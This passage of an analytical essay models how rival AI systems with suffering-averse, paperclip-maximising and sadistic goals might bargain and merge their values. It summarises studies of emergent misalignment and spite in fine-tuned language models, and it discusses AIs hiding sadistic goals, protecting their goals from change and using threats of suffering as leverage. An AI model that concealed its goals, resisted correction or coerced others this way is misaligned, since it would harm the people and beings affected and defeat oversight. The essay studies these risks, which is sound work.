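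Tomasik also considers adding up the parties' values as arrows, with longer arrows for stronger parties. If a paperclip maximiser has twice the power of a staple maximiser, the combined arrow points two steps towards paperclips for each step towards staples, which he interprets as two-thirds of the resources for paperclips and one-third for staples. This is a reasonable rule for dividing resources, but it would not work as the successor's goal, for the same reason that a 60-40 weighting of paperclips and thumbtacks produced only paperclips.

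Even as a rule for dividing resources, weighting each side by its chance of winning a fight misses some bargaining power. Suppose someone designs a staple with room for paperclips inside, while no paperclip has room for staples. The staple maximiser can now offer to include paperclips in return for more than a third of the resources, and both sides gain, though the staple maximiser's chance of winning has not changed. A party that hates suffering could have similar leverage if it controlled something B valued highly and A hardly needed, such as iron-rich planets.

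### Scaling each party from its worst outcome to its best

Range normalisation sets each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. The parties have to decide which outcomes to include, and that choice can reverse the result, even though the method seems even-handed.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives two versions, each from its own set of axioms. One sets the scale by the options that are actually available, and the other by everything that could conceivably happen in the setting. Both then add the utilities with equal weights.

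An example from the economist David Pearce supports the wider scale. Five kindergarten children choose between two options. Under the first, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale includes only these two options, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other 0, so the first option wins by four to one. If it also includes outcomes in which one of the other children dies, losing one toy barely changes a child's score, and the second option wins easily.

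A wider range can help or hurt the party that cares about suffering. The table applies range normalisation to A and B.

| Outcomes that set the scale | A's gain from the painless process | B's loss from the painless process | Weight A needs, compared with B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The painful and painless processes only | 1 | 1 | Above 100% |
| Both processes, and no production | 1 | 0.02 | Above 2% |
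| As above, and an outcome with 20 units of suffering | 0.05 | 0.02 | Above 40% |

In the first row, B's best outcome is an output of 1 and its worst is 0.98. Stretching that difference over the whole scale makes the 2% loss look as bad to B as the painful process does to A. In the second row, B's scale includes having no paperclips at all, so the 2% loss becomes small again.

In the third row, someone has pointed out a much worse possible outcome for A, with 20 units of suffering. If that outcome scores 0 and no suffering scores 1, the painful process scores 0.95 and the painless one scores 1. Stopping the painful process gains A only 0.05, so A needs a weight above 0.02 ÷ 0.05, or 40% of B's. Power-based weights give A only 11% of B's weight, which is no longer enough. The successor would choose the painful process, and A would refuse to merge because fighting gives it a 10% chance of ending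 production.

A would need more weight as the worst case got worse. If it involved 1,000 units of suffering, A would need 20 times B's weight. If suffering had no upper limit, A's utility would have no lowest value, and range normalisation would be impossible. Suffering-averse values are especially prone to this problem because a worse catastrophe is easy to imagine, whereas a paperclip maximiser's worst outcome is having no paperclips.

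Oesterheld raises a related objection. One party cares mainly about a rarely attainable state of the world, and its other preferences are minor by comparison. A second party sorts outcomes into good and bad, and most decisions affect the chance of a good one. After range normalisation, ordinary decisions change the first party's utility by a small fraction of a point and the second party's by much more. The successor would therefore serve the second party almost all the time. The first party would matter only when its extreme state was within reach, so it might have no reason to accept the compromise.

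A has the same problem, but with a worst state instead of a best one. It would influence the successor's decisions if an outcome with 20 units of suffering became likely, but would have little influence over the ordinary factories that cause suffering every day.

Peitler and Schlag's axioms also include anonymity, which requires the result to stay the same if the parties swap preferences. This makes sense for an impartial planner, but rival AI systems with very different chances of winning a war would have no obvious reason to accept it.

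### Scaling by variance

Variance normalisation divides each party's utility by its standard deviation, a measure of how far the values typically lie from their average. The scale then depends on the whole spread of values instead of only the highest and lowest, so a very bad but very improbable outcome affects it much less.

Suppose A and B first consider three equally likely outcomes: no production, painless production and painful production. A needs a weight of about 2% of B's, as it did under range normalisation. They then add a fourth outcome, with full output and 20 units of suffering, while the other three stay equally likely. A now needs about 3% of B's weight if the new outcome has a probability of 0.1%, about 9% if it is 1%, and about 26% if it is 10%. Under range normalisation, A needs 40% in all three cases because that method doesn't depend on the probabilities.

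The argument for variance normalisation is that it gives each party an equal say. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends it on these grounds against the other statistical methods in the literature. Oesterheld cites a result by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt that, under certain assumptions, only this method gives every party the same voting power.

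Giving each party an equal say through variance normalisation would help some suffering-averse parties and hurt others. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, an informal post from the Center on Long-Term Risk about the kind of cooperation Oesterheld studies, explains that this method boosts values that are unusually hard to benefit, so taking a rare chance to help them becomes especially important. This would benefit a party that worries about one improbable catastrophe. But a party that objects to suffering in almost every factory has a lot at stake in most decisions, so dividing by the standard deviation would shrink its utility.

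The parties also have to agree on the probabilities. In the example, A would do better by claiming that the worst outcome was very unlikely, even though it wants others to take extreme suffering seriously. B would have a reason to insist that the outcome was likely.

### Equal gains from the deal

Oesterheld prefers to start with each party's gain, which is its expected utility with the compromise minus its expected utility without it. The parties choose weights that make these gains equal, so that the deal is equally attractive to everyone. CLR's post describes the same ideal and suggests that the gains might be equal relative to each party's power.

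Equalizing gains still requires a common unit, but Oesterheld thinks a bad choice of unit does less harm here because every party gains something whatever the unit. The paperclip example supports this. Suppose A has a 10% chance of winning a fight, and let f be the share of production that becomes painless. A's gain over fighting is f − 0.1, and B's is 0.1 − 0.02f. These gains are equal when f is about 0.196, so about a fifth of production becomes painless, even though B would have accepted 100%.

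If the parties rescale A's utility to the range with 20 units of suffering, A's gain shrinks to a twentieth of its former size. A then needs a much larger share of painless production to match B's gain, and the fairest available deal makes all production painless. The rescaling that hurt A in a weighted sum helps it here, so a party would need to know which rule the others had in mind before arguing about units.

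Adjusting for power could take away most of A's benefit. If B's gain had to be nine times A's on the original scale, only about 11% of production would become painless, compared with the 10% A would expect from fighting. B's power would count twice, first when the parties estimated what each would get from a fight and again when they divided what was left.

"Without the compromise" is also ambiguous. It could mean that everyone fights, or that everyone except one party goes ahead with the merger. The second meaning matters if several parties share the same values. If one suffering-averse system has already joined, another with identical goals may gain almost nothing by joining and would prefer to keep its resources. Oesterheld suggests adjusting for the resources that each set of values brings in, but leaves the exact rule to further research.

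Gains that look equal when the parties sign can turn out very unequal. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each receive controls for a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, and they don't yet know which. One prefers strawberry two to one and the other prefers vanilla by the same ratio, so equal weights seem fair. If the machine turns out to make vanilla, the vanilla lover gets all the cake and the strawberry lover would have been better off without a deal. Both still had good reason to commit in advance. A and B could be in the same position if they set their weights before anyone knew how much painless production would reduce output. If it cut output by 50%, A's term might achieve nothing, and A would have no right to renegotiate.

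### What the Nash bargaining solution would give A

The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. The parties' utilities do not have to be in a common unit. Dividing A's utility by 20 divides every possible product by 20, so the same outcome still has the largest product.

Suppose A has a 1% chance of winning a fight. Power-based weights of 1 for A and 99 for B put A's weight at about 1% of B's, which is below the 2% threshold on the original scale, so the successor would use the painful process everywhere. Fighting would give A a 1% chance of ending the suffering, so A would be worse off under the power-weighted sum than if it fought, which violates A's participation constraint.

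Under the Nash solution, A's gain is f − 0.01 and B's gain is 0.01 − 0.02f. The parties maximise

(f − 0.01)(0.01 − 0.02f)

and the product is largest when f = 0.255, so about a quarter of production becomes painless. A would not accept less than 1%, and B would not accept more than 50%. The Nash solution lies exactly halfway between these limits, as it always does when the trade-off between two parties is a straight line and the halfway point is feasible.

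The painless share is 25.5 times A's chance of winning, up to 100%, so A would need a chance of only about 4% to make all production painless. If painless production lost 20% of output, the share would be only three times A's chance, and a party with a 10% chance would make 30% of production painless.

A also has a strong incentive to overstate its strength. If it convinced B that its chance was 2% instead of 1%, its share of painless production would double to 51%. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this among the unsolved problems for machines that serve several owners. A party may exaggerate what it would get without a deal so that the others offer it more. It can also improve its position by threatening to worsen what the other side would get without a deal.

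Tomasik works through a curved trade-off using the deep ecologists and animal welfarists. The ecologists now have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%, so the disagreement point is 80 for the ecologists and 20 for the welfarists. The ecologists' score is still 100 − W²/100, where W is the welfarists' score. These are some of the values in his table:

| Welfarists' score | Ecologists' score | Product of the two gains |
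|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 |
| 26 | 93.24 | 79.44 |
| 30 | 91 | 110 |
| 34 | 88.44 | 118.16 |
| 38 | 85.56 | 100.08 |
| 42 | 82.36 | 51.92 |
| 44.72 | 80 | 0 |

The product is highest when the welfarists get about 34 points and the ecologists about 88. (Solving the formula exactly gives 33.3 and 88.9.) The welfarists gain about 14 points over fighting and the ecologists about 8.

A power-weighted sum would again give the weaker party too little. With weights of 20 and 80, the successor would give the welfarists a score of 12.5, less than the 20 they expect from fighting. A weighted sum would reach the Nash solution only if the welfarists had 40% of the total weight, twice their share of the power.

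AI systems might not settle on the Nash solution. Tomasik notes that every deal in his table is stable in the limited sense that once one side has committed to its demand, the other can only take what is left or lose the deal. Other bargaining solutions rest on different assumptions about fairness, and with more than two parties there are at least three competing proposals for dividing the gains. Some of the parties might also leave and make a separate deal among themselves, which would put a weak suffering-averse party at risk if its partners could do well without it.

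### Straight trade-offs and lotteries over weights

The parties can identify the Nash solution and still find it hard to build a successor that delivers it. For the welfarists and ecologists, the right weights are enough. Each further point for the welfarists takes more from the ecologists than the last, so a successor with weights of 40 and 60 chooses the Nash solution.

For A and B, each extra percentage point of painless production reduces output by the same amount, so the successor makes all production painless if A's weight is above the 2% threshold and none if it is below. At exactly 2%, every split has the same total score, so the successor has no reason to prefer one. No weights will make it choose 25.5%. This is a serious problem when A's chance of winning is 1%, because A would refuse a deal with no painless production and B would refuse one with only painless production.

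The parties could set A's weight at exactly 2% of B's and add a tie-break rule that makes 25.5% of production painless whenever the successor is indifferent. This arrangement is fragile because if painless production turned out to lose 2.1% of output instead of 2%, the tie would disappear and the successor would abandon painless production completely. Critch suggests changing the parties' utility functions very slightly so that the trade-off becomes a curve instead of a straight line. This loses a little utility, but the parties can then use fixed weights to choose a point in the middle.

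A lottery over weights is less sensitive to small errors. The parties draw a random number that gives A a high weight with a probability of 25.5% and a very low one otherwise. Each party's expected payoff is the same as under the split. But the beings in the factories face a 74.5% chance that all production stays painful, instead of a guarantee that a quarter of it will be painless.

The draw has to happen before the successor starts work on its final goal. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, another message to the SL4 mailing list, explains why. Two AIs with opposed goals might agree to merge only if each had about a 50% chance that the successor would pursue its goal. But a machine that maximises expected utility can never value a 50-50 gamble above both of its outcomes, so the successor would never strictly prefer the gamble that made the merger acceptable. Peitler and Schlag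 make a similar point about the Nash solution, which in general does not correspond to any single ranking that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The parties can use it to choose a deal, but they would need to turn that deal into weights, a lottery or a fixed split before handing it to the successor.

### When the parties disagree about facts

Until now A and B have agreed on the probability of every outcome. When they disagree, their weights can shift after the merger, as in the bet on the cake's colour.

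Suppose A thinks some future event has a 50% chance of happening and B thinks it has a 10% chance. Neither cares about the event itself. They agree to make all production painless if the event happens and none of it if it doesn't, instead of making 25.5% painless either way. A now expects half of the suffering to disappear, about twice as much as before. B expects to lose only 0.2% of its output, compared with 0.51% under the split, so both prefer the new deal. But if B's estimate is accurate, there is a 90% chance that all production will remain painful.

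Critch shows how a successor would carry out such deals. It multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party had assigned to everything the successor has observed so far. It also uses each party's own beliefs to estimate how much an action will benefit that party. At each step it therefore maximises

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B

where P_A and P_B are the probabilities the parties gave to the observations, and E_A and E_B are the utilities they expect. In the example, let the starting weights be 2 for A and 100 for B. If the event happens, they become 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 100 × 0.1 = 10, so A's weight rises to 10% of B's and production becomes painless. If it doesn't happen, they become 1 and 90. A's weight falls to 1.1% of B's, below the threshold, and the factories stay painful.

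Critch proves that every Pareto-optimal policy follows this pattern for some pair of starting weights. If the parties share all their beliefs, P_A and P_B are always equal, so the ratio between the weights never changes and the result is Harsanyi's fixed sum.

This does not force A to gamble with suffering, because a starting weight above 3.6% of B's would keep A above the threshold whether or not the event happened. Many such tests would require a larger margin. After ten observations, each of which A had given a 50% chance and B a 90% chance, production would have stayed painless only if A had started with more than seven times B's weight.

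A may have a better theory of which machines can suffer, but that theory won't increase A's weight unless it makes a distinctive prediction about something the successor observes. Forecasts about energy supplies or the speed of chip production could affect A's weight more.

The parties might reduce the problem by sharing information before they sign. Critch's model assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, B may have seen evidence that A hasn't, and Critch suggests that A could give up some of its weight in return for it. Tomasik is fairly hopeful that very rational agents would treat each other's beliefs as evidence and end up with few factual disagreements. If so, the weights would stay close to their starting values.

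### Views on which nothing outweighs extreme suffering

Some suffering-averse views are lexical, meaning that they rank outcomes by the amount of extreme suffering and use other factors only to break ties. On such a view, no number of happy lives or paperclips could make up for additional extreme suffering.

Lexical views conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of continuity. Suppose a party prefers a flourishing world to a dull one, and a dull one to a world with extreme suffering. Continuity implies that the party will choose a gamble between flourishing and extreme suffering over a guaranteed dull world if the chance of extreme suffering is small enough. A party with a lexical view refuses the gamble whenever that chance is above zero. No ordinary utility function can represent that refusal, so Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to the full view.

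Oesterheld deals with this in a footnote. When outcomes are uncertain, nearly every choice changes the probability of what the party ranks first, at least slightly, so its lower priorities almost never affect the decision. The party can therefore usually be treated as if it cared only about extreme suffering, and a weighted sum can include that simpler goal.

Such a party could be easy to bargain with in some respects. It would give up every happy mind it had hoped to create in exchange for a slightly larger reduction in extreme suffering. It would also accept a successor that caused some extreme suffering, as long as it expected a fight to lead to more.

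But the simplification has two drawbacks. First, if the party contributes a goal that counts only extreme suffering, the successor has no reason to prevent milder suffering, even where doing so would take no resources. The party would need to add a small term for milder suffering. Second, once extreme suffering has a finite weight, the successor will accept more of it in return for enough paperclips, which the lexical view forbids.

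Some holders of the view might refuse to accept those terms, even if refusing led to more suffering. Tomasik describes research on sacred values, which people are unwilling to trade for money. Offering people money can make them more stubborn, though they are more willing to give way on one sacred value in return for another. We don't know whether AI systems would inherit this attitude from people.

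The party could ask for a successor that is itself lexical, meaning that it always puts extreme suffering first. B might accept if painless production were completely safe, since it would still get 98% of its maximum output. But if running the factories carried even a one-in-a-billion risk of extreme suffering that closing them would remove, the successor would close them. B would then get nothing, so it would rather fight unless it had almost no chance of winning.

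## What happens when one party wants suffering

A, which wants only to minimise suffering, can usually reach a deal with B, the paperclip maximiser, because B loses little by switching to a painless process. If a third party, C, wants suffering for its own sake, it gains nothing from painless production, and every reduction in suffering that benefits A is a loss to C.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* covers risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. Some of this suffering would be a by-product of large projects. Some would be deliberate, for example if malevolent or vengeful people gained control of powerful technology, or if an AI set out to create suffering. According to the guide, the worst of these risks are much less likely than human extinction. But a system that tried to cause suffering could probably cause far more than a large project would as a by-product,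 so even a small chance of such a system could account for much of the expected suffering.

### Sadism, spite and retribution

*Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, a 2024 essay, defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, at least in some contexts. The definition doesn't require pleasure, so it includes someone who wants an enemy to suffer because he deserves it, and who finds his suffering fair but doesn't enjoy it. The definition can therefore be applied to AI systems, even though nobody knows whether they enjoy things.

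Many preferences that look sadistic are not. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares mainly about art and has made her world as interesting as she can. It contains wars, loneliness and blood sports, which are common themes in art. She could relieve much of this suffering without making her world much duller, and would do so if agents elsewhere did something for her in return. She is in the same position as B.

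Spite is a different motive. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. Biologists use the word for behaviour. In *Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026), for instance, spite is an act that harms others at a cost to oneself, whatever the motive.

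A spiteful system wants a rival's preferences frustrated, so melting down the paperclips of a rival that feels nothing could satisfy it. This would not satisfy a sadist, who wants suffering. Hurting someone who had agreed to be hurt could satisfy a sadist but not a purely spiteful system, because it frustrates no preference. The motives overlap when someone wants a preference frustrated because the frustration hurts, and the 2024 essay suggests that the vast majority of human acts that look spiteful are like this.

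Spite could still produce suffering in a merger. A's strongest preference is that nobody suffers, so a party that wanted to spite A would have a reason to cause suffering even if it had no interest in the victims.

Retribution is the wish to harm those who have done wrong. Macé and colleagues count it as a kind of spite when the agent values the harm for its own sake, and distinguish it from punishment that serves a purpose such as deterrence. A retributive agent is also a sadist under the essay's definition if it wants wrongdoers to suffer, but not if it only wants them to lose their power or property.

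A retributive party doesn't need wrongdoers to exist, so a world without any might satisfy it completely. How much suffering it wants depends largely on whom it blames. Macé and colleagues point out that various belief systems have included eternal torment for sinners, and cite a review finding that people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. An AI with similar attitudes might decide that everyone who had ever opposed it deserved to suffer.

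### Could training produce such goals?

Macé and colleagues describe several ways in which training could favour spite. Others may give in to a spiteful agent more often because they believe its threats to fight even when fighting would harm it too. If developers keep only the highest-scoring agent in a group, harming the others helps an agent as much as improving does. A system might also copy vengeful behaviour from human examples, or learn a sensible habit of punishing cheats and apply it far too widely. Training may not correct a tendency to punish harshly if the threat works so well that no agent ever has to carry it out.

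In a 2025 paper on what they called emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained finished models a little further) on examples of insecure computer code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) connects this behaviour to patterns inside the model that represent disreputable characters. Strengthening one of them, a "toxic persona", made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. A small amount of fine-tuning on harmless data could reverse the misalignment, even when the data had nothing to do with alignment. A goal that a system would bring into a merger should be harder to remove, because a capable system has a reason to protect its goals from change.

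These models also don't show a single, consistent misaligned persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned one every time. Yet when given ten attempts at each test question, the legal advice version gave at least one harmful answer to 92% of the questions, and the security advice version to 97%.

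Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme answers 73% of the time, up from 19%, and was less likely to repeat an answer when asked again. Training on secure code caused smaller versions of some of these changes. Erratic role-play doesn't directly measure a model's goals, but it doesn't suggest that a steady cruel goal has formed.

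Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, came closer to testing for sadism. They fine-tuned models on personality questionnaire answers indicating narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism, sometimes on as few as 36 items. Models trained on all three sets endorsed harmful acts in 44% of dilemmas in which the harm was unacceptable on any common moral theory, up from 22% for the original models. The Machiavellian models' scores also fell from 4.64 to 2.39 on a scale where low scores indicate reactions such as joy at other people's pain. But Lulla and colleagues did not train or test for sadism as a separate trait, and a model that has just learned to give antisocial answers to one questionnaire may simply give similar answers to the next.

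Evidence from two games is mixed, and no one suffered in either. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), some models spent more on punishing the players who contributed most to the group, which looks spiteful. But the punishment a model received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it gave out in the next, so there was little sign of revenge. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models observed a player who had divided money unfairly and could pay to wipe out that player's earnings. A willingness to pay for this may reflect a taste for retribution or a concern for fairness.

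Psychologists have a sharper test for people. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadism*, participants had to complete a tedious counting task before they could blast an innocent opponent with noise. People with other dark traits were cruel when it was easy, but only the sadists would do the extra work. A comparable test for an AI would offer it two ways to the same result, one painful and one painless, and see whether it gave anything up to get the painful one. None of the model studies above did this.

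The 2024 essay says that, by default, it is very unlikely any agent would create suffering on a vast scale out of sadism. It also warns that research on the subject could spread the ideas it is meant to contain.

### A weighted sum with three parties

Suppose A, B and C are deciding how to use all their resources. As before, B's factories lose 2% of their output if they use the painless process. C's utility is S, the amount of suffering, and C can turn the same resources into S = 20 and no paperclips. All these figures are illustrative.

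The table shows how a merged successor would score each option when B's weight is 0.85.

| Use of all resources | Output | S | Score with weights of 0.10 for A and 0.05 for C | Score with weights of 0.05 for A and 0.10 for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painless factories | 0.98 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Painful factories | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Suffering only | 0 | 20 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

With the first set of weights, the successor runs painless factories and nobody suffers. If A and C swap weights, it closes the factories and devotes everything to causing suffering, so B gets no paperclips even though it still has 85% of the total weight.

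This happens because A's utility is −S and C's is S, so their weights partly cancel. The successor maximises

0.85 × output + (w_C − w_A) × S

where w_A and w_C are the weights of A and C. Only the difference between these weights matters. As long as A's weight is more than 0.017 above C's, the factories stay painless. If C's weight is more than about 0.045 above A's, the successor makes only suffering. Between these points it runs the painful factories.

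If A and C have a combined weight of 0.15, C needs only about 0.097 of that 0.15 to change the outcome from a world full of paperclips to one with none. As with paperclips and thumbtacks, a linear sum leads to one extreme or the other.

After the swap, the successor resembles a paperclip maximiser that also places a slight value on suffering. A unit of suffering adds only about 6% as much to its score as full paperclip output does, but the resources needed for that output could instead produce 20 units of suffering. A single AI with these values would behave the same way, so a system could be mostly interested in paperclips and still produce only suffering. A careless choice of scale could also cause the reversal.

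### What C would accept

Neither of these mergers would go ahead if the parties could refuse. Suppose their chances of winning a three-way fight match the first set of weights, so that A has a 10% chance, B has 85% and C has 5%. If A wins, there is no suffering. If B wins, it runs the painful factories, and if C wins, it produces S = 20. Expected suffering from a fight is therefore

0.10 × 0 + 0.85 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.85.

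C will join a merger only if expected suffering is at least 1.85, and A only if it is at most 1.85. Both would therefore accept only 1.85, which is what they would get by fighting, so a merger that includes a pure sadist does not reduce suffering. The Nash bargaining solution cannot reduce it either, because A and C can never both gain, which leaves no positive product of gains to maximise.

B can still do better than the 0.85 output it expects from a fight. If the successor devoted about 4.5% of resources to suffering and ran painful factories with the rest, S would be 1.85 and output would be about 0.955. All the gains from this merger go to B, which doesn't care about suffering.

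A would do better to make a deal with B alone. If the two unite and agree on painless production, they have a 95% chance of winning, and suffering occurs only if C wins. Expected suffering falls to 0.05 × 20 = 1.0. B also benefits, because its expected utility rises to 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931.

C would try to break up this alliance, but it has little to offer B. Even if C promised to make nothing but paperclips after a victory, B would expect only 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90 from siding with C. If the chances of A and C were swapped, A could offer B at most 0.90, even if it let every factory stay painful, while C could offer up to 0.95. B doesn't care about suffering, so it would side with whichever rival improved its prospects more.

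The alliance between A and B might also make a later settlement with C possible. C now expects S = 1.0 from fighting the two of them. B could offer C the same amount by running every factory painfully, which would bring back the suffering A had persuaded B to avoid. B's own payoff would rise from 0.931 to 1, and A would be no better or worse off than in a fight.

### What might persuade C to give up suffering

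These results depend on C wanting only suffering. Human sadists want many other things, and an AI that picked up cruelty by accident during training probably would too.

Suppose C also wants monuments to itself. If it had to choose, it would still use all its resources to create suffering, so its prospects in a three-way fight are the same as before. The table shows the least suffering possible in any three-way deal. In these deals, B does at least as well as it would by fighting.

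| Value to C of resources spent on monuments, compared with suffering | Least suffering possible in a deal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.85 |
| 25% | 1.18 |
| 50% | 0.43 |
| 70% or more | 0 |

At 50%, the deal gives C about 14% of the resources for monuments and leaves a little under half of all resources in painful factories. At 70%, C gets enough monuments to make up for all the suffering it gives up. B can accept this because the merger removes the 15% risk that someone else wins and makes no paperclips.

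The same arithmetic applies if C accepts imitations. The successor might build machines that scream and plead but feel nothing. If C valued these 70% as much as real victims, nobody would have to suffer. A true sadist would probably be harder to satisfy this way, though. According to the 2024 essay, sadists who are not also spiteful may want to witness the suffering or otherwise be certain of it, and would not target things they believed could not feel. Both C and A would want to check whether the machines felt anything, since C would want the suffering to be real and A would want to prevent it.

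Agreement is also easier when the cruelty is narrow. Suppose C wants only one enemy group to suffer and doesn't care what happens in B's factories. From a fight, it expects 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 units of the suffering it wants. A successor could use 5% of the resources to give C this amount and make all paperclip production painless. Total suffering would be 1.0 instead of 1.85, and B would get 0.931. But A would be agreeing to the torment of the enemy group, which many people who hate suffering would refuse to do even if it reduced the total.

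If C were retributive, A could ask for a successor that created no new wrongdoers, and then bargain over how much the existing ones had to suffer.

C might also care less about each additional unit of suffering. If its satisfaction rose with the square root of the enemy group's suffering, it would value a 5% chance of 20 units the same as a certain 0.05 units. The deal could then cut total suffering to a twentieth of the level for a narrow sadist with linear values.

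Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* makes a similar argument about AIs with unintended goals. Roughly, a risk-averse AI of this kind will cooperate if it thinks it is more likely to receive payment for cooperating than to succeed in a rebellion. An AI that is nearly certain of success doesn't meet this condition, so a very powerful C would have no reason to accept a one-twentieth share.

### Should the others leave C out?

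John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports the weighted sum, argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) for excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He held that our reason to help other people get what they want is our goodwill towards them, and that goodwill gives us no reason to help one person hurt another out of ill will. He excluded only a person's hostile preferences, so C's wish for monuments would still count.

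The political theorist Robert Goodin made a related case in *Laundering Preferences* (1986) for filtering people's preferences before adding them up. Respect for people is one of the main reasons to count their preferences, and it is hard to see how that respect could require us to count someone's wish to degrade another person.

Excluding C can change the outcome even when C would not get the world it wants. With weights of 0.10 for A and 0.05 for C, the successor ranks outcomes as if C were absent and A had a weight of 0.05. This made no difference when painless production lost 2% of output. If painless production lost 10%, the successor would score the painless factories at 0.765 and the painful ones at 0.80, and would choose the painful ones. Without C in the sum, the painful factories would score 0.75, and the successor would choose the painless ones.

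Harsanyi and Goodin were writing about how a society should weigh its members' preferences. A society can usually enforce its decision, but rival AI systems may not be able to. If A and B refuse to count C's sadism, C keeps its 5% chance of winning, and expected suffering is 1.0. If C's chance were 20%, expected suffering would be 4.0. Exclusion removes all the expected suffering only when the excluded party has no chance of winning, and such a party could not have insisted on joining the merger anyway.

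C may also retaliate if it is excluded. A party with nothing to gain from the successor has no reason to spare what the others value, and a retributive one might want revenge for the exclusion itself. C could threaten to cause suffering as leverage, even more than it wants for its own sake. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* warns that failing to meet an AI's demands when they are easy to meet can needlessly turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. The argument concerns developers and their own AIs, but it suggests that A and B should offer C its monuments while still refusing it victims. C's willingness to accept would depend on how much it values the monuments.

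A rule against sadists gives C a reason to hide that it is one. Even without such an incentive, half of the models that Weckauff and colleagues trained on harmful data described themselves as aligned. Asking another model to judge C may not help much. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave a language model a story about an employee whose colleagues had misled customers. Human readers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5–16.3% of their explanations of the employee's behavior. The model did so in at most 1%, unless the story included a grudge. A model that underestimates malice in a whistleblower might also underestimate it in a rival AI, though nobody has tested this.

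The filter could also remove too much. Parties that never punish anyone are easy to exploit, and *Stochastic ultimatum game* notes that spiteful behaviour may help sustain fairness in a population. Macé and colleagues see a small risk that rivals would offer worse deals to an AI that seemed less spiteful. Excluding every desire to harm might therefore weaken the parties that gave up the most, but they could still punish cheats if the rule excluded only sadism.

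What counts as antisocial also depends on who writes the rule. B might well call A antisocial because A would make no paperclips if it won a fight. A party that wanted to fill the universe with happy people might say the same if it learned that A would be just as content with an empty one. A more neutral-sounding rule could count only what each party wants for itself and ignore its wishes about how other beings feel, but this would exclude A's hatred of suffering as well as C's love of it.

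### The babyeater's dilemma

In *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, humans meet the Babyeaters, an alien species that eats most of its own children. The children are conscious and die slowly. The Babyeaters see the practice as the foundation of their morality. They value the eating but may not value the pain it causes, so they are not obviously sadists.

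The babyeater's dilemma is a thought experiment about whether humans should compromise with such beings. In one version, ten civilisations live on ten worlds, too far apart to communicate. Each has different values and cares as much about the other worlds as about its own. Each can run its world in a way that scores 10 by its own values and 1 by everybody else's, or follow a compromise policy that scores 3 by all ten sets of values. By any one civilisation's values, the ten worlds together score 10 + 9 × 1 = 19 if every civilisation follows only its own values, and 10 × 3 = 30 if they all compromise. The humans therefore do better by their own standards if they run Earth partly to suit the Babyeaters, provided the Babyeaters reason the same way.

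If the other nine civilisations followed the compromise policy while the Babyeaters went on as before, each of the nine would score 9 × 3 + 1 = 28. On these numbers, each would lose only 2 points by doing without the Babyeaters' cooperation, and many people would gladly give up 2 points to avoid any part in eating children.

The example assumes that some policy is tolerable to everybody, but there may be no such policy for A and C. If C's score were always 11 minus A's, a policy that scored 3 for A would score 8 for C, and no policy could score 3 for both. The Babyeaters are a more hopeful case, because what they value can be separated from the suffering.

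In the story, a third species, the Superhappies, makes an offer of this kind. The Babyeaters would eat their children before the children become conscious. In return, the humans and the Superhappies would adopt some Babyeater values and eat unconscious infants of their own. A would accept this immediately, since nobody would suffer.

The humans find it much harder to accept. The Superhappies also intend to remove pain from human life, because they are as horrified by humans letting their children feel pain as humans are by the Babyeaters. The Superhappies are far stronger than either species and don't need permission. The humans had been considering whether to stop the Babyeaters by force, and now they face the same treatment on the same grounds. In one of the story's two endings, the humans blow up an inhabited star system to keep the Superhappies away.

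## How threats could change what the compromise permits

B, the paperclip maximiser, can gain by threatening to cause suffering, because A, which wants only to minimise suffering, would give up a great deal to prevent it. Unlike a sadistic party, B doesn't value suffering itself and would rather not carry out the threat, because causing suffering would take resources away from making paperclips.

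In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

Suffering-averse parties are especially vulnerable to threats because outcomes they consider terrible may take few resources to produce. B's worst outcome is a world without paperclips, which A can bring about only by defeating B or wrecking its factories. A's utility has no lower bound, so B can always threaten more suffering, and it might need only a small part of its output to create far more suffering than its factories would.

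### Nash's model of threats

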